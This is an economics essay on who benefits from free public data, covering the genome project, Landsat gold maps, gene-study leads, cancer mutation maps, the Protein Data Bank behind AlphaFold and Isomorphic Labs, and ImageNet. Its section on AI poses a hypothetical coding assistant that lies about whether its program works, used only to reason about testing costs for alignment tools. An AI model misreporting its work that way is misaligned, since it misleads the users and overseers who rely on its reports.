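The best-known figure for the return on the genome project comes from the Battelle Institute, a research organisation. Battelle calculated that $3.8 billion of investment produced $796 billion in economic benefits, or about $209 for every dollar spent, and 310,000 jobs. President Obama cited the report's high rate of return in his 2013 State of the Union address. Morrow's *The Payoff of Big Science* reports that one of the study's sponsors was Life Technologies, which sold sequencing tools. The company had an interest in a high figure, though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

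The $796 billion is an estimate of gross economic output, which is roughly an industry's total sales plus the further spending those sales support. It counts costs as if they were benefits. If a hospital pays $1 million for a sequencing machine that cost $900,000 to make, output rises by at least $1 million, but the manufacturer gains only $100,000. The hospital gains whatever the machine is worth to it beyond the price, which the estimate does not include.

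Much of the spending would also have happened anyway. If the hospital would otherwise have spent the $1 million on a body scanner, buying the sequencing machine adds nothing to total output. Similarly, many of the 310,000 people would have found other work. A proper estimate would also compare the genetics industry with what it would have been without the public project. Several companies were already selling genetic data, and Celera set out to sequence the whole genome with private money, so some of the industry would surely have existed. Morrow adds that many of the discoveries in Battelle's report were made years before the first rough draft of the genome in 2000.

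The figure also cannot show who captured the benefits, because output can rise while users become worse off. If the makers of sequencing machines doubled their prices and laboratories bought just as many, the industry's measured output would rise, even though the manufacturers' entire gain would come from the laboratories.

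## Why free data helps some firms more than others

By 2003, any drug company could download the human genome sequence for free, but some could do far more with it than others. This matters to funders who worry that free data will strengthen the firms already leading a field. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which free data arrived for reasons that had little to do with where firms expected to make money. In gold exploration, small companies gained ground on large ones, while in drug research, companies that already understood the science made better use of the data.

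### Satellite maps and small gold companies

In 1972 NASA began taking images of the earth's surface with its Landsat satellites. It designed the programme for agriculture rather than mining, but the images covered such wide areas that geologists could spot features they had missed from the ground. Landsat was supposed to cover the whole earth, but some regions got usable images years after others because equipment failed or clouds hid the ground.

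*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) uses these delays to estimate how free maps affect gold discoveries. It compares how discoveries changed in a region after Landsat mapped it with how they changed over the same years in regions still waiting for a clear image. Measuring changes within each region accounts for some regions having more gold, and comparing the same years accounts for swings in the gold price.

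Landsat nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries. It also raised the share made by small exploration companies, known as "juniors", from about 10% to 25%. *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that discoveries by juniors rose by a factor of 5.8, compared with about 1.7 for large companies, known as "seniors".

Even so, the seniors probably made most of the extra discoveries. Suppose juniors made 10 of every 100 discoveries before the maps, and the total then doubled to 200. With a quarter of the new total, juniors would have 50 discoveries, a gain of 40. Seniors would go from 90 to 150, a gain of 60, even though their share fell.

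Juniors gained proportionally more, probably because they had less information to begin with. Large companies often paid for aerial photographs and ground surveys, while small ones relied on public information and what their founders had learned in earlier jobs.

In a hypothetical case, a gold deposit is worth $50 million and an unmapped region has a 10% chance of containing one, so exploring it is worth $5 million on average. A senior company with a crew nearby can explore for $4 million and goes ahead. A junior company would have to spend $8 million, so it stays away. A satellite image then shows promising rock, which raises the chance to 20% and the average value to $10 million, so both companies explore.

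Nagaraj found that the maps' effect was almost three times as strong where property rights were secure and mining rules were clear. In regions with unstable politics and uncertain regulation, seniors made more discoveries but juniors did not. Free images could replace an expensive survey, but a small company still needed a secure claim to whatever it found.

### Gene studies and false leads

The human genome sequence helped make possible genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. If a variant of a gene is more common among patients, a drug that acts on that gene might treat the disease. But the studies do not explain how the gene affects the disease, and many of the links turn out to be coincidences.

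*Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) followed what companies did with 17,965 of these leads, which came from 1,259 studies published between 2005 and 2019. Academic teams ran most of the studies, and every company could read the results at the same time. Each study scanned the whole genome, so the scientists could not favour genes that already interested companies. Tranchero used software to find the genes and diseases named in US patent applications. He then measured how patenting on each gene-disease pair changed after a study linked the two, and compared this with the change for pairs that had no reported link.

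Patent applications on a pair rose by 125% after a study reported it, but most of these leads were probably false. Tranchero counted a lead as false if no later study of the same disease confirmed it. By this test, 84% were false, or about 12 of the 14 leads in an average study. The test is imperfect, since counting a wider set of studies raises the confirmed share from 16% to 25%. About a third of the increase in applications went to false leads, and patenting on those leads brought no clear increase in highly cited patents or new drugs.

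To find out whether expertise helped, Tranchero compared companies that had already published research on the gene with those that had not. The table shows how much applications rose after a study reported a gene-disease pair, as a percentage of each group's average for all pairs.

| | Companies that had published on the gene | Companies that had not |
|---|---|---|
| All leads | 101% | 134% |
| False leads | 37% | 57% |
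| Confirmed leads | 360% | 440% |

The rise in applications on false leads is statistically significant only for companies new to the gene, as Tranchero stresses, but those companies also responded more strongly to the confirmed leads. Repeating his calculation for each group suggests that the share of extra applications that went to false leads was only modestly higher for companies new to the gene (about 36%) than for the others (about 31%).

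Another of his tests uses 9,273 cases in which the original study named the wrong gene, usually a neighbour of the right one, and the curators of a public catalogue later corrected it. Companies that had never worked on the wrongly named gene raised their patenting on it by 156% of their average, while companies that had worked on it showed no increase. This test is more convincing because it does not depend on which leads later studies happened to confirm.

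Companies that had published research applying basic genetics to the treatment of disease avoided false leads. Running clinical studies on the gene did not help, and neither did experience with the disease alone. This suggests the advantage came from understanding how the gene worked rather than from being able to test leads more cheaply.

Firms with expertise still made mistakes. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline was already targeting the gene PLA2G7 to treat heart disease when a 2010 study linked the gene to heart attacks. Other companies then rushed to target it too. In 2014, GlaxoSmithKline announced that its drug had failed in two clinical trials, and the others turned to different genes.

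Tranchero did not observe what companies spent or earned, so his results show where they invested but not how much they lost on bad investments.

### Two companies with the same 14 leads

An example with invented figures shows when expertise is worth a lot of money. Two drug companies read the same free study, which reports 14 leads, 2 of them real. A real lead earns $120 million before trial costs, and a false one earns nothing.

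The first company's geneticists can rule out 10 of the 12 false leads from what they already know, so the company pays for 4 trials. The second company cannot tell the leads apart, and it cannot test them one at a time because a rival might patent the good ones first. The table shows what each company would earn without competition from the other.

| Cost of each trial | Profit of the company that can screen | Profit of the company that cannot |
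|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $236 million | $226 million |
| $5 million | $220 million | $170 million |
| $15 million | $180 million | $30 million |
| $20 million | $160 million | $0 |

When each trial costs $1 million, the second company can test everything and still make almost as much profit as the first. At $15 million, it still runs all 14 trials but makes only a sixth of the first company's profit. At $20 million, testing every lead would cost $280 million and bring in only $240 million, so the second company ignores the study and gains nothing from the free data, while the first company gains $160 million.

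A small budget makes matters worse. If the second company can afford only four trials and picks its leads at random, it has a 49% chance of missing both real ones.

Better data can replace expertise, though. Suppose the scientists had checked their leads and published only the four that the first company would have kept. The second company would then run the same four trials and earn the same profit. A funder who wants to help newcomers may therefore do better to pay for checking leads than for producing more.

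### Cancer maps give a mixed answer

In *Charted Territory*, Kao (2023) studied another kind of free genetic data, maps of the mutations in cancer tumours. Using 168 large mapping studies, Kao tracked whether companies started phase II trials, the first major test of whether a drug works, for particular combinations of gene and cancer. Kao compared genes within the same cancer to avoid confusing the effect of a map with companies' greater interest in some cancers.

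After a study reported a mutation, the yearly chance of a company starting a trial rose by 66%. The rise was 154% for mutations likely to drive the cancer's growth and 38% for mutations that were probably harmless, so the companies examined evidently paid attention to how good a lead was.

Kao concludes that the maps favoured companies with drugs they had already tested, plausibly because regulators let these companies skip some of the early testing when they tried the drugs on another cancer. A company starting with a new drug had to do all of it. For example, in 2011 the Cancer Genome Atlas, a US government project, found mutations in the BRCA genes in ovarian cancer as well as breast cancer. Some companies were already testing drugs called PARP inhibitors on breast cancers with BRCA mutations, and could now try the same drugs on ovarian cancer.

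Kao also concludes that the maps particularly helped companies that had done little gene mapping of their own. Both conclusions depend on how one measures the increase.

| Trials by private companies | Yearly chance before the map | Rise in percentage points | Rise in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new uses of drugs already tested | 1.0% | 0.63 | 63.6% |
| Testing new drugs | 0.5% | 0.33 | 63.5% |
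| By companies with little earlier mapping research | 1.2% | 0.63 | 51% |
| By companies with much earlier mapping research | 0.3% | 0.25 | 89% |

Trials of already-tested drugs rose almost twice as much in percentage points as trials of new drugs. But trials of already-tested drugs were about twice as common to begin with, so both grew at about the same rate. Companies with little earlier mapping research had a larger rise in percentage points than companies with more, but a smaller proportional rise.

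Kao's proportional figures are the fairer comparison with the gold study, which reports market shares. They do not show an advantage for companies with tested drugs, and the companies that already knew most about gene mapping gained relative to others. Kao's study is stronger evidence that free maps increase private research than that they favour any one type of company.

### Why gold and drugs gave different answers

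The gold and gene studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they divide companies differently. Nagaraj compares newcomers with established companies, whereas Tranchero compares companies that know a particular gene with those that don't. Denali Therapeutics, a small biotechnology company, concentrates on a group of genes it calls "degenogenes", so its scientists can quickly judge new findings about them, while a large drug company may know nothing about those genes. Tranchero found that companies new to a gene reacted more strongly whether they were large or small. Free data could easily help small companies that are experts in a gene and mislead large companies that are new to it.

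The studies also count different things. Nagaraj counts gold deposits that companies found, while Tranchero mostly counts patent applications, which are attempts. If Nagaraj had counted attempts, he might have found juniors exploring many worthless sites. Newcomers also did well in the gene study when measured by attempts. Companies new to a gene filed about 71% of applications on the average gene-disease pair and about 77% of the extra applications that followed a report.

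Still, some of the difference is probably real. Tranchero suggests that satellite images were easier to interpret than gene studies, so newcomers could rank the leads without special knowledge. Mistakes are also expensive in drug development, where bringing one drug to market takes 10 to 15 years and costs about $2.6 billion on average. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require data on how often promising satellite images led to worthless sites and how much explorers spent before discovering the sites were worthless.

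The difficulty of using a lead also varies within the drug industry. Hermosilla and Lemus (2019), in *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science*, compared the growth of genome-wide findings with the number of new therapies entering development for 1,306 diseases. They treated a disease as more complex if it involved more genes or shared genes with more other diseases. More findings went together with more new therapies for simpler diseases, but there was no statistically significant relationship for highly complex ones. These are correlations, and they do not show which companies benefited, but they suggest that even a large supply of free leads may add few new therapies where the leads are hard to interpret.

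Free data should help newcomers most when its leads are reliable and cheap to test, and when established companies' main advantage was similar data they had paid for. If most leads are false and testing them is expensive, the data should favour companies that already have the expertise to choose between them. Profits aren't guaranteed in either case, because competition between companies that find the same good lead may remove most of the gain.

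### A prediction for AI

Open alignment tools also produce leads that someone has to test. Suppose researchers use a free tool for examining a model's internals and find 14 possible reasons a coding assistant lies about whether its program works. Testing each one means retraining the model without the suspected cause and seeing whether the lying stops.

On a small model that anyone can download, each test might cost $1,000 in rented computing power, so a university group could run all 14 for $14,000. On a company's most powerful model, each test might cost $1 million, and the group would also need access to the model, which the company already has. If the lying occurs only in the most powerful models, the free tool is useful to the company but almost useless to the university group.

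The gold and drug cases suggest that free alignment resources will spread their benefits widely if people can use and check them on small models, but will mostly benefit capability developers if they require a great deal of computing power or access to the strongest models. This prediction is not based on findings about AI, and it could fail if, for example, most of what researchers learn from small models also applies to large ones.

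A grant can provide computing power, because anyone with enough money can rent it, but only the developer can give access to a model it has not released. A grant also cannot quickly supply absorptive capacity, which is the expertise needed to make use of free data.

The gold study also shows why a funder should look at more than market share. A free tool could double the number of useful findings and raise the share made by small groups, even if capability developers made most of the additional findings. That might please a funder who wants a more varied research field, but it would be less reassuring to one who worries about acceleration, because the pace of AI development depends on how much capability developers gain, not on their share.

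A lottery could test part of the prediction. Suppose 100 research groups apply for computing power to use the same free tool, and the funder can support only 50. If it picks the winners at random, the winners and losers should be similar on average in everything except computing power. The funder could then judge whether a lack of computing power was a serious obstacle by checking whether the winners produce many more findings that other groups can reproduce. A developer willing to open its strongest model to some outside researchers could hold a similar lottery for access.

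The funder would need to count confirmed findings or working repairs rather than downloads or papers, because in Tranchero's study the companies new to a gene were more active than the others but chose slightly worse.

Measuring the gains to capability developers would be harder. Drug companies have to report their late-stage trials, and patent applications become public, but an AI company can use a free tool internally without telling anyone. The closest equivalent to Landsat's clouds would be a technical accident, such as a tool that at first works with one company's models but not another's. If the two companies had been repairing the relevant faults at similar rates, and the first then began repairing them faster, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the tool's value to that company.

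## How the Protein Data Bank came to train private drug-design models

Google DeepMind published how it trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, so outsiders know in unusual detail what data one AI company used from a public archive. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company with the same parent, Alphabet, has since built on that work and raised $7.7 billion from investors.

### What the archive cost, and who paid

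The archive costs little to run compared with the experiments that produce its structures. Its US data centre had a federal budget of about $7.5 million in 2023. Berman and Burley's *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* divides this into $2.8 million for checking and adding new structures, $2.2 million for preserving the collection and $2.5 million for distributing it. That works out at about $420 per new structure the centre processed and 30 cents per internet address that visited its website.

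Repeating the experiments behind the 214,070 structures then in the archive would have cost about $21 billion, or nearly $100,000 each. That estimate may be too low, since *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the typical cost of a structure at $100,000 to $300,000. But most new entries are further studies of proteins that have already been solved, and these tend to be cheaper.

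The National Science Foundation began funding the archive in 1975, and the Department of Energy and the NIH joined in 1989, according to NSF's *Protein Data Bank*. Rutgers University reports that current federal support is $49.4 million through 2028, up from $34.3 million for 2019 to 2023. Public agencies and the Wellcome Trust pay for partner centres abroad. But the laboratories that did the experiments paid most of the $21 billion. Between 2017 and 2025, universities, government laboratories and other non-commercial institutions deposited at least 62% of new structures, and companies only about 5%.

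Laboratories did not always deposit their structures, which was voluntary until 1989. That year, crystallographers published guidelines after a petition from the biochemist Fred Richards and others. Most journals later refused to publish a structure unless its discoverers had deposited it. This made the archive nearly complete for published work, but a company that doesn't publish can keep its structures secret. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies hold 100,000 or more unpublished structures of proteins bound to other molecules. Many of these companies keep a copy of the public archive on their own computers and use it with their private structures.

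Berman and Burley cite a 2017 estimate that public-sector use of the archive was worth $9.2 billion, more than 1,500 times the federal funding of the US centre. Berman co-founded the archive and Burley directs the US centre, so both have an interest in a high figure. The ratio includes the cost of running the archive but not the cost of the experiments. Replacing the structures the archive held in 2017 would have cost more than $13 billion. The return looks far more ordinary compared with that amount, although it could still be very good if researchers get a similar benefit every year.

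### What DeepMind added to the public data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape, which is hard to determine, from up to three inputs that any structural biologist could already get. The first is the order of the amino acids, which is easy to determine. The second is a list of related proteins from other species, lined up so that matching positions can be compared. If two positions tend to change together from one species to another, they probably touch in the folded protein. The third is a known structure of a related protein, though the system often does well without one.

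DeepMind trained the system on structures that the archive released before 30 April 2018. Mohnen and Gans put the number at about 170,000. The true figure is probably below 150,000, because the archive reached 100,000 structures in 2014 and 200,000 only around the start of 2023. DeepMind then had the system predict protein structures that nobody had solved, and added the highest-confidence predictions to the training data.

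The data were public, and DeepMind supplied the neural network design, the engineering and the computing power. When the first AlphaFold won a major prediction contest in 2018, academics in the field outnumbered DeepMind's team by about ten to one, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, saw the result as an indictment of how universities organise research. A typical laboratory has one senior scientist and a handful of students, too few for a large engineering project.

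AlQuraishi co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to build a fully open version of AlphaFold 2. Preparing the lists of related proteins for training took four million hours of donated computer time. Still, OpenFold largely reproduced AlphaFold 2 on its first training run and announced its version in June 2022, less than a year after DeepMind released its code. Engineers and computers were complementary assets in Teece's sense, but groups other than DeepMind could evidently obtain them. The design seems to have been the hardest part to obtain until DeepMind published it.

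The case for public funding is stronger for the archive than for the genome, which Celera set out to sequence with private money. No company was likely to spend $21 billion on protein structures to train a model that might not work. A company might have managed with a smaller collection, but even a third of the archive would have cost about as much as Isomorphic has raised in total. Burley reported that the AlphaFold prizewinners, after sharing the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, acknowledged that their work would not have happened without the archive.

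### From open code to a closed engine

Access to the models narrowed as they became more useful for designing drugs.

| System | First announced or released | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 1 | 2018 | Code, but no database of predictions |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020; open from July 2021 | Code, the trained model and a free database of predictions |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | A website with a daily limit, and later the trained model, both for non-commercial use |
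| IsoDDE, Isomorphic's drug-design engine | February 2026 | A 27-page report, but no model or code |

The AlphaFold 2 database opened with about 350,000 proteins, including nearly all of those in the human body, and grew to more than 200 million in July 2022. DeepMind at first barred commercial use of the model but later relaxed the licence. It never released its training code or the full set of prepared training data, so OpenFold had to recreate them.

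AlphaFold 2 originally predicted the shape of a single protein chain. Drug designers also need to know how a protein and a drug molecule fit together, which AlphaFold 3 could predict. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic, a company that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had founded in 2021. Isomorphic got full access to the model and the right to use it commercially, while everyone else had to use it through a website.

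More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter criticising the journal *Nature* for publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper without enough detail to reproduce the work. DeepMind raised the website's limit to 20 predictions a day and promised to release the trained model to academics within six months. It did so, but on condition that academics neither adapt the model nor use it to train another one, and DeepMind can refuse any request for the model. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to "pursue commercial drug discovery" through Isomorphic.

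Isomorphic published test results for IsoDDE but almost nothing about its methods. On the molecules least like its training data, IsoDDE correctly placed a small molecule about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller for more familiar molecules. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called the system "a major advance" but complained that "we know nothing of the details".

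It is therefore unclear how much the Protein Data Bank contributed to IsoDDE. Isomorphic told the magazine that it uses public data, artificial training data and data it tries to license. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to form partnerships that might give it access to companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the rival model Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because Corso's team is still making gains with public data. If Corso is right, Isomorphic's advantage comes mainly from its methods and computing power, and other groups may be able to catch up without drug companies' private data.

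DeepMind and Isomorphic did not need permission for any of this, because the archive lets anyone use its data for any purpose and does not require users to share what they build.

### What Isomorphic has raised and what it has earned

Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025. In May 2026, it announced another $2.1 billion from investors including Alphabet and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). A third round of $5 billion followed on 17 November.

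Investors bought shares with this money, so it is not a return on the archive or on AlphaFold. Isomorphic now has to earn profits large enough to justify what they paid. The value of those shares is closer to a return. Bloomberg reported that the third round would value the company at about $50 billion, according to *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026), but Isomorphic has not disclosed the final figure. If the report was right, at most $7.7 billion of the valuation was cash from investors, and more than $42 billion reflected their hopes for the company's technology and drugs.

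Alphabet and the other early shareholders have therefore captured a good deal of value on paper. They could sell some of their shares for cash even if Isomorphic never produces a successful drug. The later investors would then bear the loss.

Isomorphic has also earned some money from drug companies. In 2024, Eli Lilly agreed to pay it $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million. These payments are revenue rather than profit, and they total about 1% of what investors have put in. Johnson & Johnson signed an agreement in January 2026. Merck followed in November with a cancer project in which Merck will supply data and Isomorphic will design molecules, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Merck will then test, make and sell any resulting drug.

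Most of the money in such deals, which news reports often describe as worth billions, depends on milestones that the partners may never reach. A contract might promise $50 million when a drug enters human trials, $250 million if regulators approve it and $700 million if it meets sales targets. If the chances of reaching these milestones are 50%, 5% and 2%, the payments are worth $25 million, $12.5 million and $14 million on average, or about $52 million of the promised $1 billion. The contract is worth less after allowing for the years of waiting.

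Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said on 2 November 2026 that its work was still preclinical, meaning that none of its drugs had reached human trials. In January, Hassabis had expected the first trials to begin by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its third funding round, it reported positive preclinical results and said the money would help move its first drugs "towards clinical trials", but it gave no starting date. Patients have therefore not yet benefited from Isomorphic's own drugs, and the company's commercial returns are still mostly forecast.

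### What researchers and patients gained

Researchers have already gained a lot from AlphaFold 2. Before its release, fewer than 5% of the 530,495 proteins in Mohnen and Gans's study had an experimental structure, and nearly all now have a free prediction. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the AlphaFold database with DeepMind, judged about 80% of 214 million predictions accurate enough for at least some uses.

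Roland Dunbrack, a biologist at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, studies kinases, proteins that help control how cells grow. The Protein Data Bank had usable structures of the active form for about 150 of the 437 human kinases he counts. His team used those structures and AlphaFold 2, for which it paid DeepMind nothing, to predict the active form of all 437. The predictions could help in designing cancer drugs.

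Drug companies had benefited from the archive long before AlphaFold. US regulators approved 171 new small-molecule drugs between 2010 and 2018, and the archive held structural information on about 88% of the proteins these drugs target. Developers used such structures to guide the design of more than 70% of the drugs. Berman and Burley report that open access to structures contributed to all 34 small-molecule cancer drugs approved between 2019 and 2023.

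These percentages don't show how many of the drugs would exist without the archive. Drug companies also determine structures themselves, and a public structure may have saved a company a few months or made the whole project possible. But the percentages are better evidence of benefit to patients than Isomorphic's valuation, because they concern medicines that doctors can prescribe. Drug companies gained from those medicines too, and the percentages don't show how the benefit was divided between company profits and patients' health.

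Other developers soon produced alternatives to AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under an open licence two months later. Boltz-2 followed in June 2025 and could also predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. OpenFold published a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. OpenFold releases its training data and code as well as its models, so other scientists can rebuild the models.

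These groups could move quickly because the structures were public and DeepMind's paper described how AlphaFold 3 worked. IsoDDE may be harder to copy, since Isomorphic has kept its methods secret. In its report, Isomorphic claims that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2, but Corso regards the results as a new standard "to match — but also to pass".

Drug companies help pay for OpenFold because they do not want to depend on Google. The project has used about $17 million of donated computing, roughly $15 million of it to create training data. Understanding AI divides the $17 million among 37 parties, or about $460,000 each, and reasons that this is less than a company would pay to license a commercial model. The companies also get early access and a vote on research priorities. Members of the SNP Consortium paid for free genetic data for similar reasons, but some of OpenFold's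 backers are also preparing a private version trained on their own structures.

Free models such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 limit what Isomorphic can charge for IsoDDE, much as GenBank limited Celera's prices. A drug company will pay only for what IsoDDE does better. That advantage could be worth a great deal if it leads to a successful drug, and it could grow if the rivals become less open. The Boltz team has formed a company, and Chai Discovery raised $400 million in July 2026, so both may come under pressure to keep future models private.

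### Who pays for the data that later models need

AlphaFold's success could have reduced the supply of new experimental data by making experiments seem unnecessary. Mohnen and Gans tested this by following deposits in the archive from 2017 to 2025.

AlphaFold 2 reached the whole field at once, leaving no unaffected proteins for comparison, so they relied on its predictions being better for some proteins than others. For each protein, they measured coverage, the share of the chain that AlphaFold 2 predicted with a confidence score of at least 70 out of 100. They compared how deposits changed after 2021 for proteins with high and low coverage, much as Nagaraj's gold study compared regions mapped early and late. They also accounted for any changes in deposits after 2021 that were related to a protein's length, earlier research on it and five other characteristics.

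| New structures deposited | Change with full coverage, compared with none |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| A new shape of a known protein | +41% |
| A protein bound to a biologically relevant molecule | +22% |
| The first structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| A kind of fold not previously in the archive | −62% |

The 41% means that deposits rose 41% more for a protein with full coverage than they would have for a similar protein with no coverage, not that the archive grew by 41%. Few proteins have no coverage, since the average is 87%. Comparing the best-covered quarter of proteins with the worst-covered quarter is more realistic, and gives increases of 14% for all structures and 21% for further structures of proteins that had already been solved.

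The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase. Mohnen and Gans estimate that it fell by 31%, but they treat this estimate cautiously. They also found a fall when they repeated the test with a false starting date of 2016, which suggests that part of the decline began before AlphaFold 2. The same earlier trend may explain some of the drop in new families and new folds, because a protein that starts a new family was also previously unsolved.

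A laboratory studying how a drug binds to a protein can save work by starting from AlphaFold's prediction, but there is less left to discover about the basic shape of an unsolved protein, because the prediction already gives a good idea of it.

Academic laboratories made most of the additional deposits on proteins that already had structures. Their deposit rate rose by 72%, compared with 248% for companies, but it had started about 14 times as high. These figures imply about four extra structures from academic laboratories for each one from industry. Companies may have done many more experiments that they kept private, so their deposits may not reflect how much they gained.

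Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories have too little reason to produce the data that later models need. Let π be the value of an experiment to the laboratory now, through papers, grants or products, and let τ be the value of its data for later prediction models. The laboratory or its funder takes into account only a share θ of τ. The laboratory therefore ranks experiments by π + θτ, whereas their value to society is π + τ, so it ignores the difference, (1 − θ)τ.

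In this example with invented figures, the laboratory has time for only one of two equally expensive experiments and counts 10% of the value to later models.

| | Another structure of a known protein | First structure in an unexplored family |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the laboratory (π) | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Value to later models (τ) | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Value the laboratory considers (π + θτ) | $305,000 | $240,000 |
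| Value to society (π + τ) | $350,000 | $600,000 |

The laboratory chooses the known protein, although the experiment on the unexplored family is worth $250,000 more to society. The laboratory would switch if a grant paid slightly over $65,000 extra for the unexplored family.

This part of the argument is a theoretical model. Mohnen and Gans measured which structures laboratories deposited, but did not estimate τ or θ, or test whether the change makes later models better or worse. The new shapes and bound molecules that became more common are also valuable training data, especially for drug design. Isomorphic and its rivals could therefore benefit from the shift even if predictions of unfamiliar proteins improve more slowly.

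A developer could pay laboratories to study unexplored protein families, but its rivals would get any results in the archive for free, the problem Nelson and Arrow described. Drug companies can avoid this problem by trading data they already own. Merck, for example, supplies data to Isomorphic under a contract that lets Merck sell the resulting drugs. A university laboratory can't bargain with structures it has already deposited, because developers can use them for free.

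Governments have paid for this kind of exploration before. The Protein Structure Initiative, an NIH programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, chose proteins from large families with no known structure. Fewer than 3% of those proteins yielded a structure in the archive, at a cost of roughly $66,000 to $138,000 per structure. Because so many attempts fail, few laboratories would take on such work without a funder that valued the data for their own sake.

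## What companies took from ImageNet

Unlike the Protein Data Bank's terms, ImageNet's rule out commercial use, but technology companies still gained a great deal from it. The photographs probably mattered less to the largest companies than a yearly contest that showed which method of recognising images worked best.

### The dataset and the contest

Fei-Fei Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and used search engines to find pictures for each one. People then had to check the pictures. Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides from 2017, recall planning for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each. If three people checked every picture, at two pictures a second, the work would take

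40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds

or about 19 years of non-stop labelling. The team had started with Princeton undergraduates, but switched to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for pay. The finished collection had about 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

In their 2009 paper, Deng and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a grant to Kai Li, and they thank Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo for other research grants. NSF's *Decoding the Visual World* adds that Fei-Fei Li held an NSF award for early-career academics. Google and Facebook later helped sponsor the ImageNet contest, and the chipmaker Nvidia gave contestants computing power in 2014. These acknowledgements give no amounts, so any figure for the return on the public share of the funding would be a guess.

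The contest ran from 2010 to 2017. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses about each photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The table gives the results for programs trained only on the contest's own images. Most come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

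| Year | Winner | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with two universities | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 7.3% |

### What companies learned in 2012

AlexNet was a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It made about 16,400 mistakes on 100,000 test photographs, compared with 26,200 for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, which suggests that the older methods had stalled. AlexNet's error rate was just over a third lower than the 2011 winner's, although NSF writes that AlexNet cut error rates in half.

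AlexNet's design was similar to that of networks Yann LeCun had used in the 1990s to read handwritten numbers on cheques. One of LeCun's networks had 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had 60 million, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The contest therefore gave companies evidence that an unfashionable method would work with a much larger network and far more training pictures.

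Every team had the same training images and took the same test, so no team could score higher by having better data. Companies could also see how their methods compared with everyone else's. IBM, Microsoft and Adobe entered in 2013, and by then the vast majority of teams had switched to networks like AlexNet.

The contest became less informative once the best programs made few mistakes. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task.

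### Why Google paid for a published method

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, in 2012. The Chinese technology company Baidu had offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to the work. Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that Hinton instead held an auction by email among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Google won. It did not disclose the price when it announced the purchase in March 2013, according to *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), but Understanding AI puts it at $44 million.

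The three had already published their method, so Google was mainly paying for people who could make it work. Krizhevsky had spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his parents' house, and people can't learn all the skill this takes from a paper. In Teece's terms, their expertise was the complementary asset. None of the money went to the people who had built ImageNet or to their funders.

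Google also got the rights to the original AlexNet code. The Computer History Museum in California spent five years negotiating with Google before it could publish that code (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). By then, other programmers had long since written their own versions from the paper, so owning the code did little to keep the method from rivals.

Other contestants moved into companies too. Google's winning team in 2014 included Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet, who had entered the year before for the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University, respectively. The team also built on methods that competitors had published. Szegedy (2014), in *Building a deeper understanding of images*, called the progress "directly transferable to Google products", including photo search, YouTube and self-driving cars. Matthew Zeiler entered the 2013 contest twice, once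 with New York University colleagues and once for Zeiler's own company, Clarifai, whose entry won.

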